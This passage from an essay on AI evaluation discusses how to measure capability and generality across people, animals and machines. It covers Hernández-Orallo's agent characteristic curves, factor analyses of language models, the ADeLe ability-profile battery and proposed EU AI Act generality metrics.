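Hernández-Orallo argues that limited resources favour generality. If effort is proportional to difficulty and a species already solves every task up to difficulty 10, covering all tasks between 10 and 11 takes 10.5 units of effort and adds 1 unit of capability. The same effort spent on a speciality, such as a tenth of the tasks between 10 and 17.6, adds only 0.76. He also simulated 200 agents with random results on 200 items. Capability and generality were unrelated at first (a correlation of −0.01), but the correlation was 0.62 among the agents with enough capability and low enough effort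 to survive.

The argument assumes that tasks of every difficulty are equally common and equally rewarding. Hernández-Orallo accepts that an animal depending on one hard task would do better to specialise.

### What the measurements showed

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the two measures to people, other animals and machines. The last column of the table gives the correlation between capability and normalised generality.

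| Test | Test-takers | Source of difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elithorn's mazes | 496 people | features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people | Levin's Kt | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Object recognition | people, macaques, six neural networks | distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | number of odours | 0.28 | 0.16 |
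| Iris flowers | 419 classifiers | similar flowers of other species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers | 419 classifiers | depth in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atari games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | ranking of scores | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Physical cognition | 53 orangutans | ranking of scores | 0.74 | 0.13 |

The letter series show most clearly that capability and generality can vary separately. Twelve programs took the test in addition to the 48 people. Two of them, built around arithmetic progressions, reached capabilities between 11 and 12 but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed their pattern but missed simple ones that didn't. MagicHaskeller, which writes programs from examples and was not designed for letter series, scored in the middle of the human range on both measures. Among the people, the more capable also tended to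 be more general.

In Elithorn's mazes, a person traces a route through a lattice and tries to collect as many dots as possible. Capability and generality were almost unrelated across the 23 mazes. About 13% of people had a normalised generality below zero, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that these people used special strategies, such as always heading for the nearest dots or staying in the middle. Some may also have been unlucky, since 23 mazes are not many for estimating the shape of one person's curve.

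People do not always score higher on generality than machines. On a benchmark of simple interactive exercises, Q-learning, the algorithm that matched university students and staff in the 2011 trial, had about the same capability as people and a higher generality. This means that Q-learning's successes tracked the difficulty of these exercises more closely, not that it can do a wider range of things than a person. The curves pool many people and many runs, so they don't describe any individual.

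The correlation of 0.92 in object recognition is probably the weakest result, although it looks the most striking. Subjects saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it showed. The data came from 1,472 people, five macaques and six networks, which gives only eight points, one for each network and species. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that the range of difficulties was small and that each result was already an average. Under those conditions, a group with high capability can hardly have anything but a steep curve, so the set-up itself might produce the correlation. A simpler and more convincing result is that people and macaques always scored above 60% on the easiest images, and none of the networks did.

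The measure casts doubt on a standard way of scoring a memory test for rats. Each rat had to tell a new odour from one it had met before, in sessions with up to 72 odours. Researchers usually score this task by the number of correct choices before the first mistake, which treats a rat's memory as perfect up to a limit. But the rats' curves were nearly flat, with performance declining slightly from well before any such limit to well after it.

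Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. The AI systems they tested were image networks, game players, flower classifiers and small programs for letter series. None was a general-purpose language model, so the comparison is out of date for current AI.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Spearman divided people into groups of normal and low ability. Scores on different tests correlated at 0.78 on average in the low-ability group, but only at 0.47 in the normal group. This pattern became known as his law of diminishing returns, the hypothesis that g accounts for less of the variation in scores among more able people. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy and supposed that extra energy helps less when a person already has plenty.

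In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) reviews the objections to this law. Able people find many of the items easy, so their scores vary less, which can by itself lower the correlations. When Fogarty and Stankov (1995) gave harder problems to the more able group, that group had the higher correlations.

Generality in the 2021 sense could produce Spearman's pattern without any diminishing returns. As Hernández-Orallo explains, if everyone's curve is a steep step and both groups take the same test, nearly everyone in the able group will pass many of the items, and those items will add little to that group's correlations. Flat curves would not have this effect. If each group took items matched to its level, the correlations would be the same in both groups.

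Hernández-Orallo also looked for the law of diminishing returns in machines, using 23 programs that had played 49 games at five levels each in a 2015 video game competition. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.106, and it didn't fall among the better programs. When he also matched the difficulty of the games to the programs, the correlations seemed to rise slightly with ability, but the trend was significant for only two of the six group sizes. A second experiment, with automatically generated agents in very simple worlds, did not show diminishing returns either.

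The 2021 study restates the law as a claim about individuals, that more capable agents are less general. In the table, only the iris classifiers show this pattern at all clearly, and only under one of the two difficulty measures. This is decent evidence against the restated law, but it doesn't refute Spearman's, which is about how strongly tests correlate within a group. Those correlations could weaken among abler people even if each person's curve were as steep as before.

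### Objections to the measure

The iris data also show how much the results depend on the difficulty function. Each classifier assigns 150 flowers to three species using four measurements. Hernández-Orallo's released code lists 473 classifiers, and those with an accuracy below 35% were left out. Two analyses use the same classifier answers but define difficulty differently. In the first, difficulty is the share of a flower's ten most similar neighbours that belong to another species. The most capable classifier is then a neural network, and capability correlates negatively with generality. In the second, difficulty is the number of steps a decision tree takes to reach a flower's species. This makes a linear discriminant the most capable classifier, and the correlation is slightly positive.

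Even a change of scale that keeps the items in order can change an agent's normalised generality. If all the difficulties are squared, so that the scale runs from 0 to 100, the normalised generality of the agent that solves everything up to 2 and half of the rest drops from 0.33 to 0.08. Multiplying the difficulties by a constant would have no effect, and squaring them does not affect perfect steps or perfectly flat curves.

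Hernández-Orallo replies that some scales are more meaningful than others, especially if their units can be added. Levin's Kt is the main candidate, because each extra bit represents a doubling of the search. This is a good reason to prefer Kt where someone can compute it, but it doesn't help with tasks involving mazes, flowers or odours.

Another objection is that very different agents can have the same curve. The agent with 40% at every level might be guessing with a 40% chance of success on each item, or it might solve every item in two of the five domains and none in the others. The spread is 4.90 in both cases, even though only the specialist fails entire domains.

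Hernández-Orallo addressed this in 2018 by counting an item as solved only if the agent's expected success on it passes a threshold, such as 70%. The guesser's capability then falls to zero, while the specialist's stays at 4. However, estimating expected success takes repeated attempts at each item. This is easy with a program, but a person who has already solved a maze won't find it equally hard the next time.

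Guessing causes a related problem in tests with only a few possible answers. Suppose an agent solves everything up to difficulty 4 and guesses at random between two options on anything harder. Its capability comes out as 7 instead of 4, and its normalised generality as 0.57 instead of 1. A threshold would remove this problem too.

A more basic limit is that a narrow battery measures coverage of that battery only. The iris classifiers have average generality values of 0.75 or 0.84, far above those of the people in the mazes, although they can only classify irises. Hernández-Orallo concedes that a system can have "generality inside the test" while being highly specialised relative to everything outside it, and he therefore argues for sampling from all possible tasks. None of the 2021 experiments came close to doing this, so their generality values are hard to compare across tests.

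Where tasks have no intrinsic difficulty, difficulty again depends on the population being tested. In the 2005 chess championship, an opponent's difficulty was its final score in the tournament. The winner, Zappa, won every match except for a draw with the last-placed program, Fute, which lost all its other matches. That one draw left Zappa with the third-lowest generality of the twelve programs. Hernández-Orallo warns against comparing these results with those of the 2015 championship, because each had its own field of opponents.

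For the Atari games and the orangutans, the conversion instead turns each game or task into a series of yes-or-no items, ordered by difficulty. An agent passes an item if its score is above a certain rank. Passing one item means passing all the easier ones, so the agent's curve can never rise and its normalised generality can never be negative. Part of the 0.83 and 0.74 in the table therefore comes from the method.

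Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that most of these conversions depend on a population. They suggest that researchers can apply the difficulties from one population to new agents, which keeps the scale fixed but still ties it to the original population. Intrinsic difficulty doesn't depend on a population. If someone added a thousand copies of an unusual program to the sample, a factor analysis might make the other agents look like outliers, but those agents' capability and generality would not change.

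## What becomes of the g factor when the test-takers are AI systems?

The g factor describes how scores vary across a population, and AI systems have no natural population. Anyone who computes a g factor for machines must first decide which machines to include, and the result depends on that choice.

If three agents take two tests and score (2, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 8), the correlation between the tests is +1 and a single factor accounts for all the variation. Adding three copies of a specialist that scores 9 on the first test and 0 on the second lowers the correlation to about −0.25, even though the tests and the original three agents are unchanged. There is then no longer a positive manifold for g to summarise.

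Unlike human samples, samples of AI systems normally include near-copies, because developers release one model in several sizes and other developers fine-tune it or train smaller models on its output. The mix of models also changes quickly. The ADeLe Team, which includes Hernández-Orallo and develops the ADeLe test battery, argues that factor analysis works on people because the structure of human abilities is very stable over time, whereas each new generation of AI models can change the result.

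They add that factor analysis misses whatever the test-takers have in common. If nearly every model in a sample can do something, or nearly none can, that ability explains almost no variance and no factor will represent it. For example, nearly all current language models can write grammatical English, so this ability would not show up as a factor even though it matters in almost every written test.

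### Is there a universal g factor?

None of this rules out general ability in machines. In *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo looks for the most general ability in two ways, by considering all possible tasks and by seeking a construct related to every other ability, which would be a universal g factor.

If all possible tasks get equal weight, all agents score the same on average, because for every task that rewards an action there is another that punishes it. Hernández-Orallo instead spreads the weight evenly over solutions. At each level of difficulty, every solution is equally likely to be the one a task calls for, and the agent's results are then combined over a range of difficulties. Under this assumption, some agents can be better than others in general, and general intelligence makes sense as a concept without any population of test-takers.

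A g factor requires a set of agents, because it is based on correlations across them. Hernández-Orallo conjectures that g becomes stronger among more intelligent minds, the reverse of Spearman's law of diminishing returns. The evidence is thin, because the video-game programs showed only a slight trend in that direction.

### What factor analyses of language models find

Language models' test scores do yield strong factors. Ilić and Gignac (2024) note in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that people's scores on different cognitive tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. In 2023, Burnell, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found three factors in language models' scores, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A few months later, Ilić found a single general factor. In 2025, Greg Burnham of the research group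 Epoch AI used a similar method and found two components, calling them general capability and "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

The ADeLe Team attribute these disagreements mainly to changing samples of models and narrow sets of benchmarks. This is probably part of the explanation. But three correlated factors can also have a general factor above them, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, so the results may conflict less than the different numbers of factors suggest.

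A factor of this kind is useful for predicting benchmark scores. If a benchmark has a loading of 0.9 and a model is one standard deviation above average on the factor, the best guess is that the model will score 0.9 standard deviations above average on that benchmark. Such predictions can help fill in a missing score or choose between two models. They do not identify which items a model will fail, and they may not hold for models unlike those in the sample.

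Epoch's Capabilities Index uses IRT to place models and benchmarks on one scale, so two models can be compared even if they took different benchmarks, as long as results from other models connect those benchmarks. The ADeLe Team object that the scale is unstable because estimates depend on which other models and benchmarks are in the collection. Fixing the scores of a few reference models would stop the whole scale from drifting, but new data could still change the distances between the other models.

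The strong factors may simply reflect differences in scale, since larger models trained on more text tend to do better at almost everything. Suppose two tests have nothing in common except that each correlates 0.9 with model size. They will correlate 0.81 with each other, but among models of the same size they won't correlate at all. Similarly, a sample of five- to fifteen-year-olds would show strong correlations between many abilities simply because older children do better, so psychologists compare children with others of their own age.

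*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In a standard factor analysis, the dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for model size. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model fitted better on measures that penalise complexity. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than "observational scaling laws", which compress benchmark scores into a few components and relate those to performance on other tasks.

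Kearns's result is consistent with a real general factor. If extra training improves almost everything, then models do differ in overall strength. But the factor may mostly reflect how much computing power developers used, and it need not correspond to any single mechanism inside a model.

The ADeLe Team also consider it inconsistent to say both that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their performance is "jagged", meaning much better at some things than at others. This objection is weaker, because jaggedness is variation within one model, and correlations between scores depend on how models differ from one another. If every model were much better at law than at spatial puzzles, and by the same margin, the two scores would correlate perfectly even though every model's profile was jagged.

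### ADeLe: a profile in place of one score

ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") avoids the population problem by rating what each test item demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They wrote 18 rubrics, one for each kind of demand. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need for it.

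Each rubric describes levels from 0, where the item makes no such demand, to "5+", with three examples per level. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate "unguessability" rating gives the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

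The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 across the rubrics.

To measure a model on one dimension, such as knowledge of natural sciences, Zhou and colleagues take the items on which no other demand has a higher level. They plot the share that the model solves at each level of that dimension and fit a falling logistic curve. As in C-test ONE, the model's ability level is the level at which the curve passes 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, 3,785 items qualified and the ability level was 4.3. Zhou and colleagues formally define ability as the area under the fitted curve, which is almost the same number if the curve starts near 100%. This definition closely resembles the 2021 measure of capability, but it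 uses a smoothed curve for one demand at a time.

Llama solved 62% of those items. If someone repeated the 699 items at level 5 another 500 times, its accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability level would stay at 4.3. Testing more models would not change that level either.

Doing this for all 18 dimensions gives each model a profile. Among 15 models, from the early Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that reason step by step before answering did better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at identifying relevant information, even when they were small. A single score would hide this difference. The same ratings show that many benchmarks test several abilities at once. The Civil Service Examination benchmark, for instance, is meant to test logical reasoning but also depends considerably on many other abilities, so a factor extracted from such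 scores is hard to interpret.

#### How well does it predict?

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from the 19 ratings whether the model would solve an item. They measured the forest's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to one it failed. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

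Predictions based on the rubrics had an average AUROC of 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks left out. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped much more on new benchmarks. The rubrics therefore capture something about difficulty that carries over to unfamiliar material.

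These results are better evidence for the rubrics than for the ability profiles, because the random forest uses only the ratings and the model's past results. They also don't establish that there are 18 distinct abilities, since using just six of the 19 ratings generally lowered predictive power by only 0.01 to 0.03. Three ratings that involve no particular cognitive ability (unusualness, length and unguessability) together predicted success fairly well.

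#### Where the scales run out

The first version of ADeLe does not distinguish levels above 5, and the strongest of the 15 models still solved a good share of the items in the top category. Ability levels above 5 are therefore extrapolations. They also depend on assuming that success falls to zero by level 20, and this assumed point gets half the total weight in the fit. Current models are much stronger than o1, so the battery needs harder items before it can measure their abilities reliably. It is also text-only and has few items on social or spatial reasoning.

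Another problem is that ADeLe fits each dimension almost independently of the others. An item at level 4 for natural science may also require level 4 reasoning, so a model that knows all the science could still fail it because of the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how the demands correlate within the battery. A model's ability levels therefore depend to some extent on the choice of items, though not on the other test-takers.

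### Two measures for the EU AI Act

Two studies for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre illustrate the choice between these approaches. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Regulators therefore need a way to decide which models qualify.

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose using ADeLe. The team, which again includes Hernández-Orallo, chose four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. If $a_i$ is the model's ability level in domain $i$, the simplest version of their generality score is the arithmetic mean:

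$$G = \frac{a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4}{4}$$

The geometric mean $(a_1a_2a_3a_4)^{1/4}$ and the harmonic mean $4/\sum_i (1/a_i)$ are alternatives that penalise weak domains more heavily than the arithmetic mean does. Another option is to count the domains that pass a threshold.

None of these matches the 2021 definition of generality, which depends on how an agent's successes are spread over difficulty. The table compares them for three imaginary agents. The comparison assumes that levels are comparable between domains, that each domain has the same number of items at every difficulty, and that an agent solves every item up to its level in a domain and none above it.

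| Levels in the four domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | 2021 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.65 | 1.75 | 3 |

The first two agents are equally general by the 2021 definition, but the second scores twice as high on all three means. The first and third agents have the same arithmetic mean. All three means combine capability with generality to some degree. This may suit the legal definition, which requires competence as well as breadth, but "generality" is a misleading name for the result.

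The choice of mean made little difference. OpenAI's o1 scored 5.33, 5.26 and 5.19 on the three means, and GPT-4o scored 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84. The threshold mattered much more. Burden and colleagues say a threshold of 4.0 would include models that people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, but all three of GPT-4o's means fall just below 4.0.

They also suggest calibrating the levels on people, so that about one person in $10^l$ could solve an item at level $l$. Checking level 5 directly would take around 100,000 people, so the upper levels would have to rely on extrapolation. This calibration would make the numbers easier to interpret, but it would also make the scale depend on a reference population again, now a human one.

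The other study concerns models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, use principal component analysis, a method closely related to factor analysis. They standardise the benchmark scores of more than 30 models and find the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. With four benchmarks, two of general and scientific knowledge, one of mathematics and one of programming, this gives

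$$\text{Score} = 2.60\,x_{\text{MMLU-Pro}} + 3.27\,x_{\text{GPQA}} + 2.30\,x_{\text{MATH}} + 1.98\,x_{\text{HumanEval}} - 5.25$$

where each $x$ is the share of items solved. A model that solves 80% of every benchmark scores 2.87. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model, which puts the threshold at 0.99.

The score is easy to compute, and removing models or benchmarks reportedly does little to change the results. A simpler version, which puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1, gives the four benchmarks almost equal weights. A plain average would then do nearly as well, so the principal component adds little beyond a justification for averaging.

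Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the populations of models and benchmarks change quickly, and recommend updating the method every six months. Measuring a model relative to a population is easier to defend here than in most other uses, because the law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A principal component, however, is poorly suited to determining whether a model displays significant generality, because that is a question about the individual model.

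### Generality without "intelligence"

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, go further and argue that evaluation does not need the concept of intelligence. They distinguish three assumptions: "generality", that a system should do well on many tasks; "stability", that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters; and "realism", that intelligence is a real property underlying a system's successes. They argue that only generality is necessary.

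Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains for performance across all three games. Another focuses on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence", which Dhar and colleagues say cannot capture the games' conflicting demands. The example makes it plausible that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden trait. But the third engineer's failure is built into the story, so it is not evidence against such a trait.

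They also point out that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and on LMArena, where people choose between models' answers. This is a good reason not to treat ARC-AGI as a measure of overall usefulness, but it doesn't refute a general factor, which can coexist with weak correlations between particular tests.

Their strongest argument, which also underlies the 2021 measures, is that an evaluation should look at the whole agent characteristic curve and not just the average score. Assuming that a latent intelligence exists adds nothing to the observed curve, but it could help predict results on new tasks. ADeLe infers 18 latent abilities without assuming that they form a single one. Evaluators who stop treating intelligence as a single trait still have to choose the tasks and a difficulty function.

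The formula that Dhar and colleagues use for generality has a more serious problem. They attribute it to the 2021 paper, but they define spread differently:

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

where $\bar h$ is the average difficulty of the agent's successes. For an agent that solves everything up to difficulty $a$ and nothing beyond, this gives $S^2 = a^3/12$, whereas the 2021 spread is zero. With a cut-off at 4, $S$ is 2.31, and with a cut-off at 8 it is 6.53. As generality is $1/S$, the more capable agent counts as less general, although both solve everything below their cut-offs. An agent that solves only the items between 9 and 10 has an $S$ of 0.29 and counts as the most general of the three. The case for looking at the whole curve survives this mistake, but the formula does not measure what Dhar and colleagues want it to.

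### General but limited systems

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggested in 2021 that separating generality from capability could also help with safety, because developers could aim for systems that are general but limited in capability. Such a system would fail only above a chosen difficulty, so users could predict when it would fail.

Limiting difficulty would not necessarily limit harm, since some harmful tasks are easy. People could also break a hard task into many easy steps and give the system one step at a time. And developers would need a way to produce a sharp cut-off.

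Reducing a model's size might be a crude way to start, because smaller models tend to be weaker at almost everything. In Burden and colleagues' data, the small model LLaMA-3.2-3B has an arithmetic mean of 2.35 and a harmonic mean of 2.32 across the domains, so it is weak but fairly even. However, a model can be even across domains without having a sharp cut-off within each one. Zhou and colleagues found fairly steep curves for attention but much flatter ones for knowledge of social sciences, where an item's level poorly predicts whether a model will solve it.
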